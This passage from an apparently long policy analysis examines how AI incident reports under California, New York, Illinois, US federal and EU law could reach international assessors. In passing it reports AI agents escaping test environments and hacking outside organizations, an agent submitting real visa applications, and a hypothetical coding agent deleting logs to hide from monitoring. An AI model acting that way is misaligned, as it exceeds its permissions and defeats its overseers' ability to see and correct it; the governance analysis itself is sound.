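Developers may well not have been required to file any incident reports. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) quotes state officials as saying that the intrusion by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concluded that no AI breakout so far had clearly met it. Developers may still have filed some reports out of caution, and members of the public may have sent others. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief from September 2026, notes that the public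 learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies whose systems the agents breached, and government evaluators, but does not list mandatory reports as a source.

Internal-use summaries should be more numerous, because developers must send them even when nothing has gone wrong. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI as a large one. More companies have probably crossed the thresholds since then. On the default schedule, each large developer would have sent about three summaries by early December, so the total could easily be small.

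### Internal-use summaries

These summaries may be the more valuable record for an assessor, because a company may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it. If developers report honestly, the summaries would show over time which risks they saw in their unreleased systems, and when.

An earlier version of the bill would have made this information public. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing two days before the end of that year's session, lists the changes made to address opponents' concerns. One change replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries for Cal OES. Others narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to events that actually cause harm and dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030 and might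 have checked developers' accounts of internal risks.

The remaining duty, to send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, is loosely defined. The law does not prescribe the assessment's methods or the summary's length. It requires developers to assess these risks only indirectly, by making them follow their own frontier AI frameworks, which must describe how they assess and manage the risks. This helps assessors a little, because they can read a developer's published framework to see which internal tests it has committed to, and so roughly what its confidential summaries should cover.

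The three-month reporting schedule is another weakness. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after warning about the model's cyber capabilities, so a summary of the evaluations behind that warning could have reached Cal OES after the model was on sale. The law allows written updates "as appropriate" and lets the developer propose a different schedule, but it does not require an immediate summary when an internal test produces an alarming result.

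### The list of recipients

Subdivision (e) of section 22757.13 allows Cal OES or the state's Attorney General to send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Because the subdivision only requires them to consider these risks, they can still send a report containing a trade secret to a listed recipient.

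The list does not include foreign governments, international bodies or independent researchers. It is unclear whether this omission prohibits Cal OES from sending them the reports, and no court is known to have ruled on the question. One argument for a prohibition is that a state agency has only the powers the law gives it. Courts also often infer that a legislature that lists some recipients means to exclude the rest, and the list would have little purpose if Cal OES could already send the reports to anyone. However, the section does not expressly ban wider sharing or penalize officials for it. Subdivision (f) exempts the reports from the California Public Records Act but does not forbid their release.

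The case for a prohibition is stronger, because a specific list usually prevails over a general freedom to release records. A cautious government lawyer would probably treat the list as complete. Even a less cautious one would worry about having to release the record to others, because under the Public Records Act an agency that gives an exempt record to one member of the public generally can't refuse it to the next. The Act makes an exception for a government agency that agrees to keep the record confidential, but a UN panel probably wouldn't qualify. The national-security factor would also weigh heavily against sending details of a cyber incident to a body whose members include nationals of China and Russia.

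The list governs the transmission of "reports", so Cal OES could arguably warn other governments about a type of failure in general terms without passing on any company's filing. It would still have to respect trade secrets, and it could not give much detail without identifying the developer.

The restrictions are tighter for internal-use summaries. Subdivision (e) does not mention them, so on a strict reading Cal OES may not forward them even to the Governor. Under subdivision (b), the office must also ensure that only staff with "a specific need to know" can see "any reports related to internal use". The wording is broad enough to cover incident reports about internal use. If it does, the incident reports that are hardest for Cal OES to share are those about unreleased models, which assessors have the fewest other ways to study.

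The section does not expressly limit what a listed recipient may do with an incident report after receiving it. A governor who wanted to brief the UN Panel could ask Cal OES for a report and then decide what to pass on. Trade-secret law would still apply, and the developer could sue. But unlike a researcher, a governor would have a clear right to receive the report.

### Requests, contracts and hearings

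A public-records request for an incident report or an internal-use summary will fail because subdivision (f) exempts both, along with reports that employees submit under SB 53's whistleblower provisions. But the exemption does not clearly cover every fact about the reports. A researcher could request the number of reports received each month, the blank form, the filing schedules that developers have proposed, or the office's written procedure for reviewing submissions. Cal OES might find another exemption for some of these, but a count would be difficult to withhold, and it would show whether the office is receiving any reports.

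A researcher who joins the office is in a much better position. Nothing in section 22757.13 prevents Cal OES from hiring a specialist, and anyone who reviews incident reports needs to read them. Michael Chen, who helped write a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 while at the University of Oxford, now works at Cal OES. It is less clear whether "personnel" includes a consultant on contract, but it probably could if the consultant had specific duties and accepted the same restrictions as staff.

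The office has good reason to seek such help. Under an earlier version of the bill, described in an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Attorney General would have run the reporting system. The final law gave the task to an agency that handles emergencies, and LawAI argues that both offices need specialized expertise to evaluate what they receive. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and lead author of the state report that shaped SB 53, said in CalMatters before the law took effect that its practical impact would depend heavily on how the state implemented and enforced it.

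But a job or contract gives the researcher access without a right to publish. Someone who advised Cal OES and also contributed to an international assessment could not include a developer's filing in the assessment, and would have to be careful not to let it shape a claim whose real source readers could not see. More realistically, an adviser could help indirectly by persuading the office to ask for the model's name and permissions on its form, or to sort incidents into categories that researchers elsewhere already use.

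Researchers at the University of California could also argue that the university is an "appropriate" agency to receive an incident report for analysis, because California law treats it as a state agency for some purposes, including the Public Records Act. Cal OES might accept this, but the argument is weak because "appropriate" agency more naturally refers to one with a role in responding to the incident. The argument also would not help researchers obtain internal-use summaries.

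A legislative hearing could make some of the same information public. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that the Assembly's privacy committee questioned AI executives and experts on 27 October 2026 about cases in which companies had lost control of agents. Subdivision (e) allows but does not require Cal OES to give legislators incident reports for such a hearing, and CalMatters notes that even legislators may receive copies with trade secrets removed. The Legislature could also use its general power to subpoena documents, though it is unclear how that power would interact with the need-to-know rule for internal-use summaries.

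Testimony is probably more useful to an assessor than the documents. If a legislator has read a report and asks an executive about the event in public, the answer goes on the record, and anyone in any country can cite it. The legislator can also press the executive on points the four-item report left out. But lawmakers choose their questions for political and legislative reasons, and a hearing every year or so would cover only a few incidents.

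### Disclosure by developers and employees

SB 53's confidentiality rules bind the state, not the company that wrote the report. Section 22757.13 does not prevent a developer from publishing its own incident report or giving the UN Panel a copy of an internal-use summary, and the developer need not ask Cal OES first. The developer would still have to respect other obligations, such as a contract with a customer whose data the report describes.

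Some developers already disclose more than California requires. Fischer and Presta note that OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion and allowed a third-party investigation, and that Anthropic published a comprehensive report on its own breakouts. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a smaller case, in which Anthropic asked a model to complete a mock-up of a US visa form during a test. The mock-up failed to load, so the model went to the State Department's live site and used the real form. The department received 20 unfinished applications from the test in May and August, processed none, and learned of the episode from Anthropic.

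The visa case was a minor incident, but it is valuable evidence of how an ordinary technical fault can turn a test into a real action. As described, it falls well below California's threshold, so an assessor with full access to Cal OES's files would probably not have found it there.

Voluntary disclosure is also slow and selective. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's tests, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. In a Stanford study that CalMatters cites, only three of 13 companies regularly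 reported incidents.

An assessor could reduce this selectivity by asking every frontier developer for everything it sent to Cal OES in the past year. Each developer would have already written this text for the state, so it would have less room to tailor its account to the assessor. Developers could decline, and the assessor could publish a list of those that did. It would be harder to verify that the copies were complete, because Cal OES holds the originals but no provision assigns it the task of confirming their contents to outsiders.

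Employees have less freedom than their employers to share confidential summaries. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. According to LawAI, they may report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include UN panels or independent researchers. An employee who sent a confidential summary to the UN Panel would have no clear protection under SB 53 against dismissal, and the company might also sue over trade secrets.

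California's general whistleblower law is broader in one respect. It protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to a government or law enforcement agency, or to a "public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry". A lawyer might argue that the UN Panel is such a body, but the Panel does not investigate violations of California law, and an employee would be unwise to risk their career by relying on that argument.

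Contractors and outside evaluators are even less protected. The Legislature removed contractors from the protections before passing SB 53, and LawAI observes that evaluation providers get none, although frontier companies often rely on contractors for safety testing. Assessors would want to hear from some of these people most, because they see unreleased models but their careers don't depend entirely on the developer. The state's fine for retaliation, up to $10,000 per violation, would hardly deter a company with revenue above $500 million, though an employee who sues can also seek damages.

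Whistleblowers could fill gaps in the state's files, although this would not give assessors access to them. A developer that fails to report a critical safety incident breaks the law, so any employee with reasonable cause to believe that this happened may report it to a government agency. If a covered employee reports to the Attorney General under SB 53, the Attorney General may send that report to the same recipients as an incident report.

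### Proposals to change the law

The most direct solution would be an amendment adding international scientific bodies to subdivision (e), requiring them to keep the reports confidential, and stating whether they may publish conclusions based on them. A separate clause would have to cover internal-use summaries and relax the need-to-know rule. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats who receives reports and what happens after reporting as separate design choices. Both matter here, because adding the UN Panel as a recipient would achieve little if neither the Panel nor Cal OES had a procedure for what to do after a report arrives.

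The main proposals of late 2026 focus on getting more information to government. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues published on 10 November 2026, examines how California should implement SB 53. They count triage, meaning how officials sort incident reports to decide which need attention, among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. They also want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The report's summary notes that many governments will want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders, but it does not recommend that Cal OES send its own files to those governments or to researchers.

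How Cal OES triages reports could affect assessors even if they never see a file. An emergency office will put the most urgent cases first, but a scientist may learn more from a harmless event that reveals a new kind of failure. The agent that filed visa applications, for example, would rank near the bottom by urgency but much higher by scientific interest. If Cal OES sorted reports only by urgency, it might never follow up on such events, leaving only the original short statement. Adding a separate label for scientific interest would take the office little effort.

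California's own recommendations followed on 18 November. Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered them in September, and the state's Government Operations Agency prepared them in consultation with four outside experts and Cal OES. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes expanding safety incident reporting, setting baseline standards for all AI companies, and requiring independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state also wants authority to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The announcement does not specify which additional incidents companies would have to report, or add anyone outside government as a recipient of the reports.

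GovAI's brief recommends that lawmakers widen the reporting duty to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and a trial of "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage early and candid reports. It also recommends requiring developers to plan how to fix failures and ensure that lessons reach the rest of the industry. Together, these measures would make up for the lack of detail in the four-item report much more effectively than a longer form would.

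They could also make developers more resistant to outside access. A company would not want a foreign government to have a detailed account of a near miss that it wrote under a safe harbor. If lawmakers promised confidentiality in return for candor and later added the UN Panel to the recipients, companies might write less. An amendment that let Cal OES send the Panel a redacted version, after giving the developer a chance to object, would be less likely to have that effect.

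The proposal for independent testing might help assessors more than wider incident reporting. It builds on two recently signed laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. If the state also required these testers to publish their methods and main results, an international assessment could cite them without access to confidential material. Reports sent only to Cal OES would just give the office a third stream of confidential information.

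Lawmakers may take up these questions soon. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, promised at the October hearing to introduce a comprehensive package of bills when the Legislature returns. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use existing powers instead of waiting. Cal OES might be able to improve its form under existing powers, but adding an international body to the list of recipients would almost certainly require a new law.

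## New York, Illinois and the route through the US federal government

California's Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports to the federal government but has no express authority to send them abroad. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws with different rules on who receives a report and where the recipient may send it. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The legislature replaced the act's original text with the version in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Illinois's law is SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The three states' laws differ in some ways, but they define a critical safety incident identically, and each gives a developer 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority of an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

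| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; Attorney General also receives incident reports |
| Normal deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Permitted recipients of incident reports | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | "Other governmental entities" | Same four as California |
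| Permitted recipients of internal-use summaries | None named | "Other governmental entities" | None named |
| Risks to trade secrets and security | Officials must strongly consider them | Officials may consider them | Officials must strongly consider them |
| Public-records requests | Exempt | Exempt, with a doubt about summaries | Exempt |

The shorter deadline will bring reports in sooner, but they may contain less, because a company's engineers may know little about an incident's cause after three days. The required contents are also as brief as California's. In all three states, developers may amend a report later but don't have to. New York's office may be able to fill some of the gaps, because the RAISE Act lets it consider requiring further information after an incident.

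New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) has already opened registration for large frontier developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office is small, and Governor Kathy Hochul announced its first full-time hire only in September, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. But its parent department has long experience with companies' confidential files because it supervises banks and insurers. DIGIT must also publish a list of registered large developers, so assessors will be able to see which companies should be filing internal-use summaries.

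### Sharing information about internal use

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) criticize state laws that restrict sharing information about internal use. They argue that states often lack the expertise and resources to deal with national security threats, and that a worrying discovery is much less useful "if locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

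The text of SB 315 supports their complaint. Its sharing clause, like California's, covers only incident reports, and a separate provision restricts reports about internal use to staff "with a specific need to know the information". If a summary shows that an unreleased model has become much better at automating AI research, but nothing has happened that counts as a critical safety incident, Illinois officials have no express authority to tell the federal government.

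New York's clause expressly covers both incident reports and internal-use summaries. Staff who read reports about internal use must be "authorized to know the information", a looser test than a specific need. DIGIT must consider sending records to the state Attorney General, and may also send them to other government bodies after weighing factors such as the severity of an incident and the need for coordination. The statute's phrase "at their discretion" is ambiguous, since "their" could refer to the department or to the recipients. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), treats the discretion as the department's, which is the more natural reading.

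The RAISE Act also contains what looks like a drafting error. It exempts internal-use reports "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one" from public-records requests, but the duty to send those summaries is in section 1422. Someone could therefore argue that summaries in DIGIT's own files have no special exemption. A court might well correct the error, and even if it didn't, New York's general trade-secret exemption would protect many of the details. The Act separately exempts any report that DIGIT has passed to another government body.

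*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York share confidential reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would help states without a reporting law. But New York exempts the reports only from requests under its own public-records law. A state that received a report would have to protect it under its own rules, and developers would reasonably worry about the state with the weakest protections.

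Illinois may still give assessors more than New York does, because it will require developers to publish audit reports, which assessors can read without anyone having to transfer them. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year, who must have access to the unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings. The audit covers the whole section of the law that contains the duty to send internal-use summaries, so the published report should show whether the developer sent them, though it need not show what they contained. Incident reports fall under a different section, which the audit doesn't have to cover.

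### Which federal body could receive a report

California and Illinois name "the federal government" as a recipient without specifying an agency, and New York's wording is broader. State officials can therefore choose which part of the government receives a report, and their choice affects whether it could be passed on.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would be the most useful scientific recipient. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology and represents the United States in the international network of government AI institutes. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, so its staff could compare a report with their own findings. But CAISI is not a regulator, so if a state sent it a three-sentence incident report, it could ask the company for the missing logs but could not demand them.

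A report about a cyberattack might instead go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency or the FBI. The National Security Agency might want one about a model that can find serious software flaws. These agencies are used to working with allied governments, and in an emergency they could act faster than a standards body. They are also more likely to classify the information. The United States can share classified information with cleared officials of an ally, but members of the UN Panel would have almost no chance of seeing it.

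### What federal confidentiality law permits

Once a federal agency receives a report, the state's public-records exemption no longer protects it. The agency must instead apply the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which allows anyone in any country to request the agency's records. A Panel member could file a request with CAISI. FOIA bars intelligence agencies from fulfilling requests from foreign governments or their representatives.

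FOIA's fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtains from outside the federal government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Most internal-use summaries would pass that test easily. The exemption less clearly covers a bare statement that an incident happened, because a federal appeals court held in 2023 that information doesn't become "commercial" merely because its release could harm a business. The agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, unless another exemption applies. An assessor might therefore obtain a date and a heavily redacted description.

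The prohibition on sharing comes from a different law, the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose a company's trade secrets, or information about its processes and operations, in any way "not authorized by law". An official who breaks this law faces a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. Courts generally treat the Act as covering at least everything that the fourth FOIA exemption covers.

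In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a regulation can make a disclosure "authorized by law", but only if the regulation has the force of law and rests on a power that Congress granted. An agreement between CAISI and a foreign institute would not be enough by itself, however carefully it protected the information.

A regulation lets the Food and Drug Administration share companies' confidential commercial information with foreign counterparts that promise in writing to protect it. CAISI has no known equivalent and probably could not write one without a new statute, because Congress has not given it general power to regulate AI developers. EU law has an express clause on confidentiality agreements with third countries. Arnold and Llerena cite this clause in arguing that the United States and its close allies should exchange selected information about AI security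 incidents.

CAISI can still share information that the Trade Secrets Act doesn't protect. It could tell partner institutes that a coding agent had deleted logs to hide its actions, without describing the company's systems. There are so few frontier developers that the partners might guess which company it was. CAISI could also design a test for the same behavior, run it with other institutes on models already on sale and publish the results. Assessors could freely cite those results, which would show whether other models behave the same way but not how often the original model did so inside the company.

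### One report from New York to an assessor

Suppose a developer discovers in March 2027 that a coding agent used by its staff has deleted log entries to hide its actions from monitoring, and suppose the circumstances meet the legal definition of a critical safety incident. The example starts in New York, because its law has the widest sharing clause, and ends with a body such as the UN Panel.

| Transfer | Permission needed | Is it available? |
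|---|---|---|
| Developer to DIGIT | None, because the RAISE Act requires the report | Yes |
| DIGIT to CAISI | Authority to share with another government body | Yes, in the RAISE Act |
| CAISI to Britain's AI Security Institute | A statute or regulation that authorizes disclosure, or the developer's consent | No known statute or regulation |
| AI Security Institute to assessor | CAISI's agreement, and any further consent its own permission requires | Only if the institutes arrange it |
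| Assessor to readers | Permission to cite or describe the report | No known procedure |

This route first fails when CAISI tries to send the report abroad. The developer's consent would solve the problem, but a developer willing to consent could have sent the report directly to the assessor without involving either government. The official route is useful mainly when a company does not volunteer its records, and in those cases CAISI lacks the consent it needs to share them.

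An incident report filed in California or Illinois would get equally far, because both states may send incident reports to the federal government. An internal-use summary filed in either state would not get as far, and would probably stop at the first office that received it. A summary filed in New York could reach CAISI, but would then meet the same obstacle as the incident report.

Even a new federal permission would leave two transfers to arrange. Britain's institute would normally have to promise not to pass on the developer's report without American consent, and CAISI might not want material from one of its most important companies in a UN document. The International AI Safety Report has a practical advantage because the British institute provided the secretariat for its 2025 edition. The institute's staff might not need to send the developer's report to another organization, but their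 promise to CAISI would still apply, so they couldn't show it to about 100 outside contributors.

DIGIT may be able to send reports directly to Britain's AI Security Institute without going through the federal government. The RAISE Act doesn't define "governmental entities", so the term could cover the institute, which is part of the British government. The Trade Secrets Act applies to federal officials, so it would not prevent DIGIT from sharing reports this way. The main federal trade-secret statute also exempts otherwise lawful activity by state bodies, although a developer could still sue on other grounds, for example by arguing that the state had taken its property.

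The word "other" is a weakness, because in a law about a state office, "other governmental entities" may mean only American ones. The public-records protection in the same clause supports that reading, because it relies on a New York law that could not protect a document in London. A court might also object to a state making its own security arrangements with foreign governments. The UN Panel has a weaker claim than the British institute to be a governmental entity, because the Panel's members serve in a personal capacity.

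DIGIT could reduce the uncertainty with a regulation, because the RAISE Act authorizes it to write implementing rules. The regulation could name foreign AI institutes as possible recipients, require written promises of confidentiality and give developers time to object. It would be much easier to adopt than an act of Congress and would cover internal-use summaries as well as incident reports, but it would not settle every constitutional question.

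### Federal bills

Federal legislation could end state reporting or create a better channel, and members of Congress have proposed both so far in 2026. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would preempt, or override, state laws on AI development for three years. According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), the draft would also have extended the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through fiscal 2035. That law encourages companies to give the government technical details of cyber threats, but it excludes foreign powers from the outside bodies it covers, so extending it would not have filled the gap between CAISI and a foreign institute.

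Obernolte and Trahan then introduced a fuller bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (LegiScan). It would require developers to report incidents and undergo annual audits (PolicyRisk, *HR9925*). As introduced, it would also have preempted new state obligations on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting (BillTrack50). In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would override state AI laws. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Congress has passed neither proposal.

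A federal regulator that received reports directly would shorten the chain by one step. It could also have the legal power to demand details, which CAISI lacks. But its staff would be subject to the Trade Secrets Act, so the route abroad would stay closed unless Congress added a clause on foreign or international recipients. If Congress also ended state reporting, assessors would lose the possible direct route from New York. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that a possible federal bill is drawing on core elements of the state laws. The usual state sharing clause would be a poor model because it names no foreign body and leaves out internal-use summaries.

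A federal law that left state laws in force could still change which incident reports the states receive. New York, California and Illinois all allow developers to follow a designated federal standard instead of the state's incident-reporting rules. New York requires those developers to send DIGIT a copy of each report when they file it with federal authorities, so its records would remain complete. California and Illinois don't require copies, but Illinois may designate a federal standard only if that standard also requires independent audits.

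Any new federal channel could take years to produce its first report. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of a proposed federal framework, cites the example of the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Four years after Congress passed the act, the government still had not settled how to define the incidents companies must report.

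## Files held by the European AI Office

The EU's AI Office has more power over AI developers than any of the American offices. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require changes and have a model withdrawn from the market. Unlike the three state laws, the AI Act also has an express clause on sharing confidential records abroad. But the clause covers sharing only with foreign regulators, and many of the documents an assessor would want are still in the providers' own archives.

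### The technical file

The duty to keep technical documentation is in Article 53 of the Act. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. Annex XI of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the Act's formal name, sets the minimum contents:

- the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, release date and license
- the design and training process, with the reasons for the main choices
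- the type and origin of the data, how the provider selected it, and how it checked for unsuitable sources and bias
- the computing power and time that training took
- known or estimated energy consumption

The file on a model with systemic risk must also describe the provider's evaluation methods and results, any adversarial testing, and changes made through fine-tuning.

The files contain far more than the public summaries of training data do. An assessor could use the computing figures to check outside estimates of how fast training runs are growing, and the energy figures to fill one of the gaps the UN Panel has listed. The test results would be harder to compare across companies, because Annex XI does not prescribe particular tests.

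The file stays with the provider until the AI Office asks for it. Under the EU's Code of Practice, as published in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, a request will state its legal basis and purpose and cover only items "strictly necessary" at that moment for the AI Office's tasks or a national authority's supervisory tasks. National authorities go through the AI Office, which can request information on their behalf, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

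The Act also limits the purposes for which the Commission may request information. Under Article 91, the Commission may request the file, or additional information needed to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The European Commission's *Article 91* lists one other ground, a request from the EU's own scientific panel. The AI Office therefore could not collect energy figures for every large model just because the UN Panel wanted them. It could request the same figures to check that providers had documented energy use properly, but it would then hold them for that purpose.

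Signatories of the Code must keep old versions of the file for ten years after a model goes on the market. An assessor who learns in 2029 that a 2026 model behaved strangely can at least expect the documentation to exist. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the documentation.

### Reports that arrive without a request

Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from attack. Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and carry out these duties by following it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Signatories send the AI Office three kinds of document without waiting for a request.

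| Document | When the AI Office receives it | What an assessor could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security framework | Before the model goes on the market, and after each update | Risk tiers, planned safeguards, forecasts of future capabilities |
| Model report | Before the model goes on the market | How the provider assessed and reduced the risks of that model |
| Serious incident report | Within 2 to 15 days, then every four weeks until the provider resolves the incident | What happened, the model's part in it, the cause and the remedy |

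The forecasts may be the most valuable item. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the Code's text, a provider must estimate in its framework when it expects to have a model above the highest risk tier it has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the provider must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. None of SB 53's ten subjects for a published framework is comparable. Comparing several companies' estimates for cyberattack or biological weapon risks would give governments better warning than testing models already on sale. However, tiers differ between companies, so an assessor would also need each company's definitions.

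According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the model report describes the model and the provider's risk assessment. Under the Code, providers should also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A specialist can judge from even five samples whether a test measured what the provider says it measured. Published system cards, by contrast, often contain only examples the company picked.

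Incident reports are also more detailed than California's. They cover the timeline, the harm, the affected parties, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The first report can be incomplete, but the provider must add what it learns and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. California lets developers decide whether to amend their reports. The shortest deadlines are two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

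The AI Office will also receive some reports about finished products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a July 2026 amendment gives the Office exclusive supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Providers of those systems will send their serious incident reports to the Office instead of a national authority. The Office will then hold reports about both a company's model and the products built on it, which should make it easier to trace a failure from one to the other.

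Providers write all of these documents themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. The AI Office already has the legal power to test models, so it could check a reported result in a way that Cal OES cannot. A provider's figure would be much stronger evidence for an assessor if the AI Office had reproduced it.

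### The information requests of 2026

The AI Office almost certainly made its first formal demand for information on 24 August 2026, the date given by Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents providers in the EU and so deals directly with such requests. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as 1 September, but two news reports from 26 August rule that out. In Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that the Commission had used its new powers that week. Borak (2026) reported the requests the same afternoon in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The later date may come from a second wave of coverage, such as Boursorama's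 *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), which appeared on 1 September.

More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to Borak. The questions fell into two groups. All of these companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, and Virkkunen said the Commission had written to those that had not published a training-data summary or had ignored informal questions. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions on safety:

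- how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor a model after release

The second and fourth items could help an international assessment directly. For example, written answers from several companies would show how much access evaluators actually get.

The answers will not form a complete set, however. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers received no request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. The AI Office began such compliance dialogues in August 2025, a year before it had any enforcement powers, and calls them its "first tool of choice". It may therefore hold only meeting notes and volunteered documents from the most cooperative companies, and formal answers from less cooperative ones. Even an assessor with access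 to all of this material could not treat it as replies to the same survey.

Mätzler reports that each letter was titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, that term means a request the Commission sends by letter. If a company does not answer, the Commission can adopt a formal decision requiring an answer and fine the company for not giving one. The AI Office seems to have borrowed this sequence, since Euractiv reports that an unanswered request can lead to a second one backed by fines. The AI Act is a little stricter than competition law on the first step, because under Article 91 the provider "shall supply" what the Commission requests.

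In October the Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments over the summer and hacked other organizations. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected organizations in the EU. According to Uuk's newsletter of 24 November, which summarizes a report by the news site Rapporteur, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, how the companies had changed their safety practices in response, and whether new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

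The question about monitoring is unusual because it concerns a scientific trend as well as a company's conduct. International assessors need the same information, and the two companies may have answered the question with unpublished internal results.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. According to Stanciuc's account of the report, the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers models under test, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. Formal investigations would probably produce the best records yet on how AI agents escape, but they would also make those records harder to obtain, because EU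 law protects open investigations separately from trade secrets.

### The confidentiality rule, paragraph by paragraph

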